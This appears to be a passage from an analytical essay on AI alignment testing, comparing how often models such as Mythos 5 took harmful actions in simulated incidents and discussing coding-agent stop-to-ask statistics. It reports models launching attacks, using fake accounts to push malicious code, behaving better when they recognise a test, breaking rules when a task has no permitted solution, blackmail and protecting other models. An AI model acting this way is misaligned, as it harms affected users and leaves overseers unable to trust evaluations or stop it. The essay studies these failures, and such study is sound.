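Later models did better in these tests. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In AISI's own experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks that the researchers could analyse.

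AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarizes the dispute as whether the newer models had better training or are just better at noticing a test. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues observed that Opus 5.5 wrote more often that somebody might be evaluating its alignment, and that models which write this generally do not attack. Both explanations could be partly right.

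The difference matters for predicting behaviour outside a test. Suppose a model recognises an alignment test in 80 per cent of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in half of the others. Its measured attack rate is 10 per cent, but its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 50 per cent. An older model that never notices tests and attacks in 40 per cent of runs would have a measured rate four times as high, but would be slightly safer in situations where neither model suspects a test.

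A model can also recognise that its environment is simulated without thinking that anyone is judging its conduct, and this can raise the measured rate. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better where the harm would be real. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

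Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model recognised that it was in a simulation, because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are in real use. This seems right, since Mythos 5 made that mistake about a living person in July. Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves less credit, because the model might have behaved differently if it had not recognised the test.

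### Agents that stop to ask

Evidence from ordinary use is more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

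The table gives the most common reasons for its stops, in a sample of 500,000.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only some of these stops are evidence of cooperation. In a third of them, the agent asked for a password or a test result that it needed, which an agent that cared only about finishing would also do. In another 46 per cent, the agent offered a choice or sought approval when it could have gone ahead alone. These stops are the best evidence here that the agent has no strong interest in holding control for its own sake. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the habit comes at least partly from training.

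The figures do not measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't. Out of 1,000 stops, 110 would be requests for approval. That would cover nearly all the actions that needed approval if there were 120 in those sessions, but only a tenth of them if there were 1,100. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the results. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping.

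Interruptions reveal some of the questions that agents failed to ask. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in some of these cases the agent presumably should have asked first. A proper test needs situations where researchers know beforehand that asking is right, as in the Oversight Game's software-tool scenarios. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent asks when it has no reason to avoid asking.

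### Asking is easier than stopping

The agent that offers its user a choice of approaches and the one that makes fake accounts to win an approval come from the same company and, in part, from similar training. No single model of the agent fits both, but the condition for willing deference in the off-switch game suggests why the same payoff could produce both behaviours. An agent that cares mainly about completing its task gains by asking questions, because most answers help it finish, but it fails at the task if it obeys an order to stop.

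Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant to book a room for 20 people, and the assistant's payoff differs from hers. It will readily ask which building she prefers. The difference in payoffs affects what it does only if every room is full and she has forbidden it to move other people's bookings, because it can then either report failure or break the rule.

An agent like this would look cooperative in almost any record of its work. If one task in 1,000 had no permitted solution, and the agent broke the rules in 80 per cent of such tasks and in no others, 99.92 per cent of its tasks would be free of violations. Its user could reasonably rely on its questions about buildings and still be wrong to rely on it to stop.

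This kind of task pursuit, often backed by bad reasoning, explains most of the incidents better than a settled goal or a plan to escape control does. The main exceptions are the 2025 blackmail and the later case studies of models protecting other models. Clark's argument about human override applies to agents with settled goals, but Clark leaves open whether today's trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Behavioural experiments alone can't settle that, because a capable agent with a settled goal might comply whenever it suspected a test.

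Researchers can study more closely the situations where an agent can only stop by failing its task. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.
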